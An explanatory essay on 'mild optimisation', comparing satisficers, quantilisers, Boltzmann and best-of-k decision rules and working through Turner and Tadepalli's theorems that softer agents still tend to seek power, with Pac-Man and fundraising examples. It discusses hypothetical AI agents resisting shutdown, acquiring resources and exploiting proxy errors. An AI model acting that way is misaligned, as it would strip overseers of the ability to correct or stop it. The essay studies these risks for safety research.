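# "Don't optimise too hard" as a safety idea: do softer decision rules make agents less likely to seek power?

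## What does it mean for an agent to optimise less hard?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system, such as a chess program or a delivery scheduler, that chooses among options according to an objective. An agent optimises when it looks for the option that scores highest on that objective. A recurring idea in AI safety is that an agent would be less dangerous if it did this less thoroughly. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of agents, calls this approach "optimizing less hard". The agent picks at random from the options that are good enough, which makes extreme options improbable.

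Researchers have turned this idea into several exact decision rules, which are procedures for turning a ranking or scoring of options into a choice, possibly a random one. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) proved in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that under several softer rules, agents have the same statistical tendency to seek power as agents that always choose the best option. How much this counts against the idea depends on what "less hard" means, and people use the phrase in quite different ways.

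### Outcomes, lotteries and expected utility

An outcome is one way that things may turn out. Few plans lead to a single outcome for certain, so the theory describes a plan by its outcome lottery, a probability distribution over the outcomes that the plan would bring about. A utility function gives every outcome a number, higher for better. The expected utility of a plan is the average of those numbers over everything that might happen, weighted by probability:

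EU(x) = Σ x(o) · u(o), summed over all outcomes o,

where x(o) is the probability that plan x leads to outcome o, and u(o) is that outcome's utility.

Suppose an agent raises money for a charity, and its utility is the sum raised in thousands of pounds. A national advertising campaign, paid for with a loan, has a 50% chance of raising £20,000 and otherwise raises nothing, so its expected utility is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 10. A maximiser is an agent that always picks an option with the highest expected utility.

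Very different objectives can favour the same intermediate steps. The fundraiser, the chess program and the delivery scheduler all do worse at their tasks once somebody switches them off, and extra money or computing time would help most of them. An instrumental tendency is a tendency to pursue something because it helps with many different goals. The standard examples are survival, resources and keeping options open. As Turner and Tadepalli remark, there are relatively few goals for which dying is a good idea. (Their "power" has a narrow technical sense, roughly the ability to bring about many different outcomes.)

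### Four softer rules

A softer decision rule is one that does not always pick the top-scoring option. Four such rules come up again and again.

A satisficer accepts any option whose expected utility reaches a threshold t. In the formal results it then picks uniformly among the acceptable ones:

P(x) = 1/N if EU(x) ≥ t, and 0 otherwise,

where N is the number of options that reach t. If no option does, Turner and Tadepalli's formula returns zero for everything, which leaves open what the agent would do.

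A Boltzmann-rational agent picks options with probability proportional to the exponential of expected utility divided by a "temperature" T:

P(x) = exp(EU(x)/T) / Σ exp(EU(c)/T), summed over all options c.

Under this rule, the probability of choosing each option depends only on the gaps between scores. An option that scores T points more than another is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen. As T falls towards zero, the agent becomes a maximiser, and at very high T it chooses almost evenly among the options.

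Best-of-k sampling draws k options at random and takes the best of those. With n options, no ties, and draws that may repeat, the option ranked r from the top wins with probability

P(r) = [(n − r + 1)^k − (n − r)^k] / n^k.

The first term counts the ways all k draws can land at rank r or lower, and the second removes those where they all land lower than r. With k = 1, the choice is purely random.

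The quantiliser comes from Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It needs one more ingredient, a base distribution: a starting distribution of options from which it draws. MIRI's *New paper*, the announcement of Taylor's work, suggests weighting actions by how likely a human is to perform them. The quantiliser ranks the options by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q of the base distribution, and draws at random from that part. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, writes the rule for a finite list, with D for the base distribution:

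P(x) is D(x)/q if x lies wholly inside the top fraction, the remaining probability if x straddles the boundary, and 0 otherwise.

When q = 1, the agent imitates the base distribution. As q shrinks towards zero, it picks the best option with nonzero probability under the base distribution. No option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution, and Taylor's safety bound depends on this limit.

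The names are not quite settled. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) uses "quantilising" for an agent that picks uniformly at random from all states whose observed reward reaches a threshold. By the definitions above, that agent is a satisficer.

### The rules on one menu

In this example, the fundraising agent has five plans, and we assume that human fundraisers choose among them in the proportions shown in the "human base" column. The other columns follow from the formulas. "Uniform base" means that the quantiliser starts from an even distribution over the five plans.

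| Plan | Expected utility | Human base | Maximiser | Satisficer, t = 6 | Boltzmann, T = 2 | Best of 2 | Quantiliser, q = 0.5, uniform base | Quantiliser, q = 0.5, human base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National campaign | 10 | 1% | 100% | 33.3% | 63.6% | 36% | 40% | 2% |
| Gala auction | 8 | 9% | 0% | 33.3% | 23.4% | 28% | 40% | 18% |
| Sponsored run | 6 | 30% | 0% | 33.3% | 8.6% | 20% | 20% | 60% |
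| Cake stalls | 4 | 40% | 0% | 0% | 3.2% | 12% | 0% | 20% |
| Collection tins | 2 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 1.2% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Average score of the choice | | 4.6 | 10 | 8.0 | 8.9 | 7.6 | 8.4 | 6.0 |

From the top down, the campaign, the auction and the run make up 1 + 9 + 30 = 40% of what humans do. The other 10 percentage points of the top half come from the cake stalls. Dividing each share by q = 0.5 gives the last column, with 2% for the campaign, 18% for the auction, 60% for the run and 20% for the cake stalls.

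The national campaign is the extreme option, and people almost never try it. A softer decision rule does not by itself make an agent unlikely to choose it. The satisficer runs the campaign a third of the time, and the Boltzmann-rational agent runs it nearly two thirds of the time. Only the quantiliser with the human base runs it rarely, 2% of the time, and as a result it has the lowest average score of any agent in the table.

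Best-of-k and the quantiliser use only the order of the options, while the satisficer and the Boltzmann-rational agent also use the size of the scores, so t and T must be in the same unit as the scores. If someone restates the scores in pounds instead of thousands of pounds and leaves T at 2, the gap between the campaign and the auction grows from 2 to 2,000, and the Boltzmann-rational agent effectively becomes a maximiser.

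### Where satisficing comes from

Herbert Simon coined the word "satisficing", and his agent searches through options rather than drawing one uniformly at random. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon, 1955) gives the example of a person selling a house who considers 15,000 dollars an acceptable price. Offers arrive one after another, and the seller takes the first that is good enough. The seller may accept 16,000 dollars even though 25,000 would be better, because the seller may have to accept or refuse one offer before seeing the next. *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (Simon, 1978), his Nobel lecture in economics, gives the general rule: the decision-maker has an aspiration for how good an alternative to find, and stops searching at the first that meets it. The aspiration rises when good options are plentiful and falls when they are scarce, so a fruitless search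 does not leave this agent stuck.

On the fundraising menu, with a threshold of 6, an agent that starts with the collection tins and works upwards will always choose the sponsored run and never evaluate the national campaign. If it starts at the other end, it will always choose the campaign. The agent's choice therefore depends on the order of search, and Simon conceded that there was no theory to predict that order in a case like chess. The uniform draw removes this dependence, but it defeats Simon's purpose because the agent must first have a complete list of plans and know which ones are acceptable.

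Later writers have added variants, particularly for "bandit" problems, in which a learner repeatedly tries actions whose average rewards it does not know. The satisficer in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018) explores until some action beats the aspiration level, then greedily exploits what it has found. One version in *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning* (2018) targets the first action on a numbered list whose reward comes within a set margin of the best possible reward, so the threshold depends on the optimum. A theorem about one of these agents need not hold for the others.

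Simon was interested in how people and firms make decisions when they can know and compute so little. In chess, by his rough estimate, eight moves by each side allow about 10²⁴ legal variations, and a player who looks for a clearly won position instead of the best move could get by with examining fewer than 100. Satisficing is also not always a second-best method. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022), a survey of more than sixty years of research, finds that satisficing typically does worse than optimising under risk, where the probabilities are available, but can be highly effective under uncertainty, where they are not.

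### Three things that "optimise less" can mean

Simon's house-seller stops early because continuing would be costly or impossible. The satisficer in the formal results can evaluate every plan but still chooses at random. People use "not optimising too hard" to describe both cases, as well as a third in which the goal itself is modest. The three need separate treatment because each changes a different part of the agent.

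Giving an agent a goal that is easy to satisfy changes how outcomes are scored, but not the agent's decision rule. Suppose the charity needs 6,000 pounds for a new roof, and utility is 1 if it gets the money and 0 if it doesn't. Utility can't exceed 1, but a maximiser still prefers a plan with a 0.9999 probability of success to one with 0.999. It will do a great deal more to gain that difference if the extra activity doesn't reduce its utility.

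Under a softer rule, by contrast, the scores stay the same, but the agent sometimes chooses an option other than the highest-scoring one. All the softer columns in the table show rules of this kind.

An agent may also optimise less hard because it is worse at finding plans or carrying them out, even if neither its goal nor its decision rule restrains it. Turner and Tadepalli discuss DQN, an early deep reinforcement-learning algorithm, which explores so poorly in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* that no assignment of rewards to the game's items gets it out of the first room. In 2022 they said that the reinforcement-learning agents of the time were harmless for the same reason, since those agents could not learn the complicated action sequences needed to resist their designers. This kind of safety disappears as the algorithms improve.

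An agent that chooses softly can still be skilled at carrying out its choice. Turner and Tadepalli point out in a footnote that randomly turning a steering wheel is different from driving to a randomly chosen destination. A satisficer that draws among outcome lotteries does the second, because only its choice of lottery is random. If it draws the national campaign, it takes out the loan, buys the advertising and runs the campaign as competently as a maximiser would.

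In best-of-k sampling, a small k may be a limit the designer chose deliberately, or it may be all that the computing budget allows. The formula is the same in both cases, but only the deliberate limit will remain when computing gets cheaper.

### Measuring optimisation pressure

One way to quantify how softly an agent optimises goes back to Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It starts with the fraction of all possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one the agent achieved. The base-two logarithm of one over that fraction gives the agent's optimisation in bits, so each extra bit halves the fraction. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) uses the example of an agent that achieves the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least as good, so the fraction is a quarter and the agent has exerted 2 bits of optimisation.

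The same arithmetic applies to a draw from the top fraction q of a base distribution. The target has size q, so the draw applies

log₂(1/q) bits

of optimisation pressure. For the top half that is 1 bit, for the top 10% about 3.3, for the top 1% about 6.6, and for the top millionth about 20. The figure also has a direct reading for the quantiliser. Since no option can become more than 1/q times as likely as before, b bits of pressure allow the probability of any one option to double at most b times.

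Optimisation pressure here means how strongly a choice concentrates on high-scoring options, not how much work the agent did. An agent that receives a ready-made ranking and draws from its top 1% applies 6.6 bits of pressure with hardly any computation. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that the measure leaves out the number of trials, and another preferred to keep the word "pressure" for search effort. The objection is fair when judging how capable an agent is. It matters less when comparing decision rules, because a softer rule limits what the agent chooses, however little computation the choice takes.

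A more serious problem is that the number of bits depends on the base distribution. Choosing the national campaign outright takes log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, if all five plans start out equally likely, but 6.6 bits if the base distribution is what human fundraisers do. The two quantilisers in the table each use 1 bit, because both draw from the top half of their base distribution, yet one runs the campaign twenty times as often as the other.

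Even a uniform base depends on how the plans are listed. If we list the national campaign nine times, once for each of nine advertising agencies, the menu has thirteen plans, and more than half of them are national campaigns, all with the top score. A quantiliser with a uniform base and q = 0.5 then runs a national campaign every time, up from 40% of the time, although its nominal pressure is still 1 bit.

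## Why might weaker optimisation make an agent safer?

Softer decision rules reduce performance. On the fundraising menu, the quantiliser with the human base scores 6.0 on average, while the maximiser scores 10. The two main arguments for accepting this loss concern errors in the objective and how little extra resources help with a task that is already nearly certain to succeed.

### Errors at the top of the ranking

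A proxy is the objective that designers actually give an agent, and it matches what they want only in part. The argument from flawed proxies runs as follows:

1. The agent's objective is a proxy.
2. The proxy's errors are largest among the plans that score highest on it.
3. A softer agent seldom chooses those plans.

Therefore, a softer agent seldom runs into the proxy's largest errors.

The argument depends mostly on premise 2. One reason to believe it is statistical. A plan can rank at the top because it is good or because its score is too high, so the top-ranked plans include a disproportionate number of overrated ones. Another reason comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Taylor et al. (2016) quote in a research agenda for MIRI. An objective usually depends on only some of the variables that a plan affects. An optimiser will often push the others to extreme values, and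 one of them may be something people care about. MIRI's example is an agent that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

*Embedded Agency* describes four ways in which a proxy can diverge from a goal, ordered roughly by how much optimisation it takes for each to appear. The first is ordinary statistical overrating. In the second, the proxy and the goal are only correlated, so raising the proxy does nothing for the goal. In the third, stronger optimisation finds extreme plans for which the old relationship no longer holds. In the fourth, adversaries manipulate the proxy on purpose. If this ordering is right, weak optimisation helps most against the later failures and least against ordinary overrating.

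Engineers already act on similar reasoning. Taylor et al. mention early stopping, where a programmer stops training a model before it fits its training data as closely as it could, because a closer fit would make it worse on new data. They also mention that game designers often limit how far ahead the computer player searches, because winning is a poor proxy for giving the human a good game.

The fundraising agent's objective is also a flawed proxy, because it counts the money raised but ignores costs. Suppose the loan for the national campaign is £12,000. The campaign's true average is then 10 − 12 = −2, in thousands of pounds, so the plan that scores highest on the proxy is actually the worst. The middle column below shows the charity's true average under each rule. The last column shows the average if the sponsored run has the same hidden cost instead, perhaps because the council charges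 for closing the roads.

| Decision rule | Cost hidden in the campaign | Cost hidden in the sponsored run |
|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | −2.0 | 10.0 |
| Boltzmann, T = 2 | 1.3 | 7.9 |
| Best of 2 | 3.3 | 5.2 |
| Quantiliser, q = 0.5, uniform base | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| Satisficer, t = 6 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Quantiliser, q = 0.5, human base | 5.8 | −1.2 |

Every softer rule beats the maximiser when the proxy's error is in the top-scoring plan, but they all do worse than the maximiser when the error is in an ordinary plan. The quantiliser with the human base then does worst, because it copies the human habit of organising sponsored runs. Premise 2 is a claim about the proxy and the available plans, so changing the decision rule cannot make it true.

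### Gains at the margin

The other argument would apply even if the objective were correct:

4. When a task is already almost certain to succeed, seizing resources or resisting shutdown can add only a little expected utility.
5. An agent takes such steps only if gains of that size affect its choice.
6. Gains of that size do not affect a softer agent's choice.

Therefore, a softer agent with such a task does not seize resources or resist shutdown.

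MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017) gives the example of a robot whose goal is to put a sandwich in a room. Walking over and making one might succeed 99.9% of the time. Part of the remaining risk is that a person steps in and switches the robot off. A policy that makes such interventions less likely might raise the chance of success to 99.9999%, so a maximiser prefers it. The extra 0.0999 percentage points would matter little to anyone, and an agent that could accept 99.9% would not need to interfere with the off switch.

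Premise 4 holds only for tasks that are easy without the extra resources. The same talk also covers tasks such as curing cancer or building a million houses. Success at these probably depends mostly on money and computing power, so if an agent's threshold is demanding, every acceptable plan may begin with acquiring a great deal of both. Settling for "good enough" therefore doesn't prevent power-seeking when an agent with modest resources can't reach the threshold.

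The four softer rules support different premises. Best-of-k sampling and the quantiliser are meant to secure premise 3, that the agent seldom picks from the very top. With n options, best-of-k picks the top one with probability at most k/n, and the quantiliser has its 1/q limit. The satisficer is meant to secure premise 6, since it ignores all differences above its threshold. The Boltzmann rule also supports premise 6 if its temperature is high enough. At T = 0.1, an advantage of 0.001 makes a plan only about 1% more likely to be chosen than its rival. The Boltzmann rule gives much weaker support to premise 3, because it favours plans with large leads, and a badly overrated plan may have one.

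None of the rules is designed to make premise 5 true. Premise 5 assumes that an agent will not do something it has no need to do.

### Painting one car pink

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, calls the desired property "mild optimisation". In his example, somebody asks an AI to paint one car pink. A mild optimiser paints the car and stops, rather than filling the galaxies with pink cars or labouring over the twentieth decimal place of its score. Taylor et al., in a research agenda that Yudkowsky co-wrote, informally describe the aim as a system that achieves its goals pretty well, with pretty high probability, using plans that are clever but not as clever as possible. They list designing such a system as an open problem.

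It is easy to confuse mild optimisation with a low-impact penalty, which changes the objective:

score = success at the task − λ × impact,

where "impact" measures how much the plan changes the rest of the world and λ sets how heavily that counts. An agent that maximises this score still tries as hard as it can. It will drive the measured impact as close to zero as possible, which puts the full force of its search on any flaw in the measure. Taylor et al. describe a system that builds a house for someone under such a penalty. Living in a house changes a person's life, and a crude measure counts that as impact, so the system may get a better score by building the house and then keeping the owner out.

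A mild optimiser would settle for a fairly low impact rather than try to minimise it to the last decimal place, so it would be less likely to find the plan with the locked-out owner. But mildness alone doesn't rule out side effects, because a plan can take little effort to find and carry out and still do enormous damage. Yudkowsky therefore treats mild optimisation and low impact as complementary, and would like the car-painting agent to have both.

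### A modest goal under a maximising rule

The easiest way to try to get mildness is to leave the maximising rule alone and give the agent a goal that it can satisfy completely. Let utility be 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. A second pink car is worth nothing, and no outcome is better than success. The expected utility of a plan x is then

EU(x) = 1 × P(at least one pink car) + 0 × P(none) = P(at least one pink car).

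The agent maximises its probability of success. If painting a car and going home succeeds with probability 0.999, and painting it, hiring a guard and stockpiling paint succeeds with probability 0.9999, the agent will choose the second plan, even though the difference is only 0.0009.

The agent may also have no stopping point. Suppose each car it paints has an independent 0.001 chance of not counting, because the paint flakes or the shade is wrong. The probability that at least one car counts is 0.999 with one car, 0.999999 with two, and 1 − 0.001ⁿ with n. This probability rises with every car but never reaches 1, so there is no best number of cars even though the utility function has a ceiling. More paint, more money and better protection against shutdown all remain useful.

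Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, makes the same point with the enchanted broom that Mickey Mouse uses to fill a cauldron in *Fantasia*. The broom gets no credit for extra buckets. But if it is 99.9% sure the cauldron is full, it still has a reason to fetch more water, in case there is a leak or "full" means slightly above the brim. Soares attributes this to the broom maximising the *expectation* of its score.

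A penalty for effort would change the result. If each extra car reduced utility by 0.00001, the agent would stop at two, because the second car adds 0.000999 and the third only about 0.000001. But the designers would then have to set a penalty for everything the agent might use or disturb. Russell's warning about unconstrained variables would still apply to anything they forgot.

*Superintelligence 12* (Grace, 2014), a post from an online reading group, suggests other ways to make an agent less ambitious, including risk aversion and short time horizons. Risk aversion doesn't help in the pink car example, because when there are only two possible outcomes, a cautious agent and a reckless one both prefer whichever plan makes success more likely. A deadline is more useful. If the car has to be pink by six this evening, a paint factory that opens next year is no help, but the agent still has every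 reason to use whatever it can get before then.

### Bostrom's paperclips

The best-known version of this point is in *Is the Default Outcome Doom?*, a chapter of philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom describes an AI whose goal is to make at least one million paperclips. Even after making a million, the AI has a reason to continue. Whether it has reached its goal is an empirical question, and a sensible reasoner never gives exactly zero probability to having failed. Making more paperclips lowers that probability a little, and the AI gives up nothing it values by doing so.

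Changing the goal to exactly one million paperclips stops the overproduction, since extra ones would now spoil the result. The AI can still count and recount the paperclips and inspect each one for defects. It might also build ever more computing hardware to check its reasoning and memory for errors. Bostrom then widens the target to anything between 999,000 and 1,001,000 paperclips, but the outcome is the same because the chance of a miss falls without ever reaching zero.

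This goes further than the pink car example because the AI keeps acting after it has succeeded. The argument's strength depends on some conditions, several of which Bostrom states: the AI maximises expected utility, its goal has no penalty for wide-ranging effects, and it is powerful enough that nobody can stop it. The legal scholar John Danaher (2014), writing for the IEET, a technology-ethics think tank, did not know what to make of such far-fetched possibilities, and thought they might or might not become probable with an advanced AI.

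A real program could stop because of rounding. Ordinary 64-bit arithmetic rounds any number within about 10⁻¹⁷ of 1 to exactly 1. With the figures above, an agent that stored its probability of success would compute no further gain after the sixth pink car. If it stored its probability of failure instead, it could continue past a hundred cars. Relying on this accident would be unwise, and Bostrom's argument still shows that a modest goal does not by itself make a maximiser's behaviour modest.

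### A threshold on expected utility

The alternative is to change the decision rule. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) distinguishes a true satisficer, which needs only a certain amount of *expected* utility, from an agent that needs only a certain amount of *utility*. The two are easy to confuse, but the second agent still maximises expected utility, using a utility function that has a ceiling.

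In Armstrong's example, a satisficer gets one point of utility per paperclip and has a target of 9. A plan with a 90% chance of making ten paperclips and a 10% chance of making none has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 = 9, which meets the target. If the agent instead maximises a utility capped at 9, the same plan has an expected utility of only 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, and the agent will keep checking and counting to bring that closer to 9.

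For the pink car, we can set the threshold at a 0.95 probability of success. Painting one car and going home succeeds with probability 0.999, so the agent may do that and stop. This is an improvement, because the maximiser of the same goal had to reject that plan. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) describes satisficing as a possible partial solution to the dangers of strong optimisation. It is only partial because the threshold excludes plans that are too likely to fail but has no upper limit. The agent may also choose a plan that uses a continent's industry to reach a probability of 0.99999999, or one that builds a separate maximiser to paint the car.

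Bostrom considers an AI that stops searching once it finds a plan with a 95% chance of success. If the first plan it thinks of is the one that maximises the probability of success, that plan passes the test and the AI has no reason to look for a gentler one. Taylor et al. say that satisficing would work fine if a system found easy strategies before extreme ones, but they doubt that it always would. For example, a clever system told to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips might begin by considering "make as many as is physically possible".

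Such an extravagant plan could come first because "make as many as possible" is very short to describe, even though it is a huge plan to carry out. Bostrom also warns that what seems natural to a person need not seem so to a superintelligence. However, a search that starts with short sequences of actions that use few resources would consider the small job before the large one, as people usually do.

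Premise 5 fails here because the satisficer, though it doesn't need the continent's industry, has no reason to avoid taking it. A Boltzmann-rational agent is in nearly the same position. If it can choose only between the plans with probabilities 0.999 and 0.9999, and T = 0.1, it picks the one that takes more resources 50.2% of the time. The tiny advantage hardly affects its choice, as premise 6 requires, but the agent still takes the extra resources about half the time.

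A satisficer's choice therefore depends on more than its threshold. For an agent that searches, like Simon's, it also depends on the order in which plans come up. *Defining a limited satisficer* makes this order part of the agent's definition. If the order is partly random, each plan has some probability of being chosen.

The simplest random case is the uniform draw used in the formal results, where the satisficer is equally likely to choose any plan that reaches its threshold. Suppose that 100 plans reach the threshold of 0.95, and that 97 of them begin with the agent acquiring more money or machinery than one car could need. The satisficer will then do so 97% of the time, even though it gains nothing from it. If only three of the plans begin that way, it will do so 3% of the time. The chance that an agent with a soft rule seeks power therefore depends on how the rule chooses among the plans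 it accepts and how many of those plans involve seeking power.

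## Do agents that partly ignore expected utility still tend to seek power?

Alexander Turner and several co-authors turned this kind of counting into theorems, beginning with maximisers. Their paper *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) considers an agent that moves among a finite set of states, with a reward function that gives each state a number. They measured a state's power by how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions and excluding the reward for the current state. If rewards are independent random draws between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can either stay for good or move to one other state for good has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such draws. They proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options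 open. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes shutdown as an extreme way of giving up future options. An agent that maximises its long-run average reward tends to avoid shutdown, because it is a single dead end and there are usually many other places to end up.

These proofs covered only optimal policies, so a softer agent might still have behaved differently. Turner and Tadepalli then dropped the assumption of optimality.

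### Three endings for Pac-Man

Their running example reduces the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player through a maze, to three possible endings. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him at once. If he goes right, he can end the game with a cherry or an apple. The agent can bring about any ending with certainty, so the expected utility of choosing an ending is just its utility. Going right counts as seeking power because Pac-Man stays alive and can still choose between two endings.

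Suppose the three utilities are 10, 5 and 0. There are six ways to assign these numbers to the cherry, the apple and death, and the six resulting utility functions form an orbit. In general, the orbit of a utility function contains every function you can get by rearranging its values among the outcomes. If all d outcomes have different values, the orbit has d! members. Repeated values make it smaller, so the orbit of 10, 0, 0 has only three.

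Turner and Tadepalli work out what four agents would do under each variant. The last four columns show the probability that Pac-Man survives. They include the minimiser, which always picks the option with the lowest expected utility, to show how little the result depends on the agent doing well.

| Cherry | Apple | Death | Maximiser | Minimiser | Boltzmann, T = 1 | Satisficer, t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
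| 10 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.5 |

The maximiser dies in only two of the six variants, those where death has utility 10. The minimiser also dies in two, when death has utility 0, because minimising a utility function is the same as maximising its negative.

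The Boltzmann-rational agent gives the three outcomes weights of e¹⁰ ≈ 22,026, e⁵ ≈ 148 and e⁰ = 1. It therefore chooses the outcome worth 10 with probability 22,026/22,175, or about 0.993. At this temperature the agent behaves almost exactly like the maximiser, and it favours survival in the same four variants.

With a threshold of 3, the satisficer accepts the outcomes worth 10 and 5 and chooses between them at random. In the two variants where death is worth 0, both acceptable outcomes are fruits, so Pac-Man always survives. In the other four, they are death and one fruit, so survival and death are equally probable. Turner and Tadepalli write in their table's caption that survival is strictly more probable in two thirds of the variants for all four agents. That is true of the other three, but for the satisficer the fraction is one third. Their theorem still holds because of how they define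 "most".

### What "most" means

Let A be the set that contains only death, and let B contain the two fruits. Write p(A | u) for the probability that the agent picks something in A when its utility function is u. Turner and Tadepalli say that B beats A for most orbit elements, by a factor of n, when every orbit satisfies

(number of variants with p(B | u) > p(A | u)) ≥ n × (number of variants with p(A | u) > p(B | u)).

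Turner and colleagues had already compared this to a vote, for the case n = 1. Each variant of the utility function has one vote, and a tie counts as an abstention. A variant that favours survival by 0.51 to 0.49 counts as much as one that favours it by 1 to 0.

For the maximiser, the minimiser and the Boltzmann-rational agent, survival is more probable than death in four variants and less probable in two, so the inequality holds with n = 2. It also holds for the satisficer, where the counts are two and zero, since 2 ≥ 2 × 0. In general, the inequality guarantees that B is at least as probable as A in at least n/(n + 1) of every orbit. With n = 2 that is two thirds, and the satisficer exceeds it because survival is at least as probable as death in all six variants.

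An agent can meet the definition without having any tendency at all. If the satisficer's threshold is 11, no outcome is acceptable, so the formula gives every outcome a probability of zero. The vote is then 0 to 0, which satisfies the inequality for any n. Pairwise votes also may not combine into a single ranking. Turner and colleagues point out that the variants that favour state A over state B may differ from those that favour B over C.

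The definition applies to each orbit separately, so the inequality must hold among the variants of any utility function we start with. This is useful because we don't have to assume how likely an agent is to value cherries more than apples. But the count does give every variant within an orbit the same weight.

### Retargetability

In the maximiser's column, each variant that leads to death is a small change away from one that leads to survival. For example, if death is worth 10 and the cherry 5, swapping those values makes the agent choose the cherry. The swap changes the agent's utility function but not its decision rule.

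Turner and Tadepalli call a rule simply retargetable from A to B if there is one fixed reassignment of values that makes the rule favour B whenever it favoured A under the original utility function. Two different utility functions remain different after the same reassignment, so each variant under which the rule favours A has its own partner under which the rule favours B. The variants favouring A therefore can't outnumber those favouring B.

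An agent can be retargetable through a parameter other than a utility function. Turner and Tadepalli also describe a Pac-Man agent whose only setting is a number from 1 to 6. Pac-Man dies if the setting is 1 and survives otherwise, so five of the six settings lead to survival. Swapping 1 with any other number redirects the agent from death to survival. A "stubborn" agent is not retargetable, because it chooses death at every setting.

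An agent that picks one of the three endings at random also technically counts as retargetable. It chooses death with probability 1/3 and a fruit with probability 2/3 under every utility function. The definition requires a reassignment to change something only if the agent favours death, which this agent never does.

### The counting proof

Simple retargetability only shows that B gets at least as many votes as A. To get a factor of n, we need n different ways to redirect the agent, and they must not lead to the same variants.

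Write φ·u for the utility function that results from applying the reassignment φ to u. A rule is n-fold retargetable from A to B if, for every orbit, we can choose reassignments φ₁, …, φₙ that meet three conditions for each variant u that favours A:

1. Every one of φ₁·u, …, φₙ·u favours B.
2. Every one of them is a parameter that the rule can actually take.
3. If i and j are different, φᵢ·u is never the same as φⱼ·v, for any variant v that also favours A.

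By Theorem 3.6, if a rule is n-fold retargetable from A to B, then in every orbit at least n times as many variants favour B as favour A. The proof only requires counting the variants that favour each.

1. Apply φ₁ to all the A-voters. By conditions 1 and 2, the results are all B-voters.
2. A reassignment can be undone, so it never turns two different variants into the same one. The number of results therefore equals the number of A-voters.
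3. Do the same with φ₂, φ₃ and so on up to φₙ. This gives n groups of B-voters, each as large as the set of A-voters.
4. By condition 3, no variant belongs to two groups, so together the groups contain n times as many variants as there are A-voters.
5. All of these variants are B-voters. There may be other B-voters as well, so

number of B-voters ≥ n × number of A-voters.

We can check this by hand for the maximiser in Pac-Man. Write each variant as (cherry, apple, death). The A-voters are (5, 0, 10) and (0, 5, 10). Let φ₁ swap the values of death and the cherry, which gives (10, 0, 5) and (10, 5, 0). Let φ₂ swap the values of death and the apple, which gives (5, 10, 0) and (0, 10, 5). These four variants are all different, and the maximiser survives under each of them. So n = 2, and the vote is 4 to 2.

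Condition 3 is easy to overlook. Turner and Tadepalli construct an artificial rule for which three of the six variants favour death. Each of these has two swaps that lead to survival, but the swaps overlap and reach only three different variants instead of six. Three variants therefore favour each outcome, and the factor of 2 is lost.

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) restates the theorem for an agent that chooses between two sets of actions, with a list of rewards as the parameter.

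### Copies of a set

The theorem alone doesn't establish which rules are retargetable in which situations. For agents that choose among outcome lotteries, Turner and Tadepalli answer this by comparing the set of lotteries that require power with the set of those that don't.

Let C be the set of all lotteries available to the agent. B contains n copies of A if there are n swaps of outcomes, each its own inverse, such that the i-th swap turns A into a subset Bᵢ of B and leaves the other copies unchanged. Each swap must also leave C as a whole unchanged. In Pac-Man, swapping death with the cherry turns {death} into {cherry} and leaves {apple} unchanged, and swapping death with the apple turns {death} into {apple} and leaves {cherry} unchanged. Both swaps leave C unchanged because all three endings are available before and after, so B contains two copies of A.

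Having more options than A isn't enough to make B the more common choice. Suppose that if Pac-Man survives, he can't choose a fruit directly, only one of two gambles. One gives a 60% chance of a cherry and a 40% chance of an apple, and the other reverses these chances. B still has two options and A has one, but no swap of outcomes turns certain death into a gamble. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 8 and 0 to death, the cherry and the apple. A maximiser chooses death when death is worth 10, and also when it is worth 8, because the better gamble is then worth only 0.6 × 10 = 6. It chooses to survive only when death is worth 0. It therefore chooses death in four of the six cases.

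When copies do exist, there can be a great many. In the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, Turner and Tadepalli consider an agent that maximises the reward for whatever appears on the screen after 1,000 steps. The agent can stay in the first room or leave it. Far more screens are possible if it leaves, since it can see other rooms and more combinations of points and items. The factor n is the number of screens that require leaving divided by the number that don't, rounded down. If a million screens required leaving and a thousand didn't, at least 1,000 variants of any reward function would favour leaving for every one that favoured staying.

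### Seven decision rules and a general theorem

Proposition A.11 in Turner and Tadepalli's appendix applies this to particular agents. Suppose the menu C is finite, B contains n copies of A, and the swaps leave C unchanged. Then B beats A for most orbit elements, by a factor of n, under each of these rules:

- maximising expected utility, where a set counts as chosen if it contains a best option
- choosing uniformly at random among the best options
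- minimising expected utility
- Boltzmann rationality, at any temperature above zero
- best-of-k sampling, for any k
- satisficing, at any threshold
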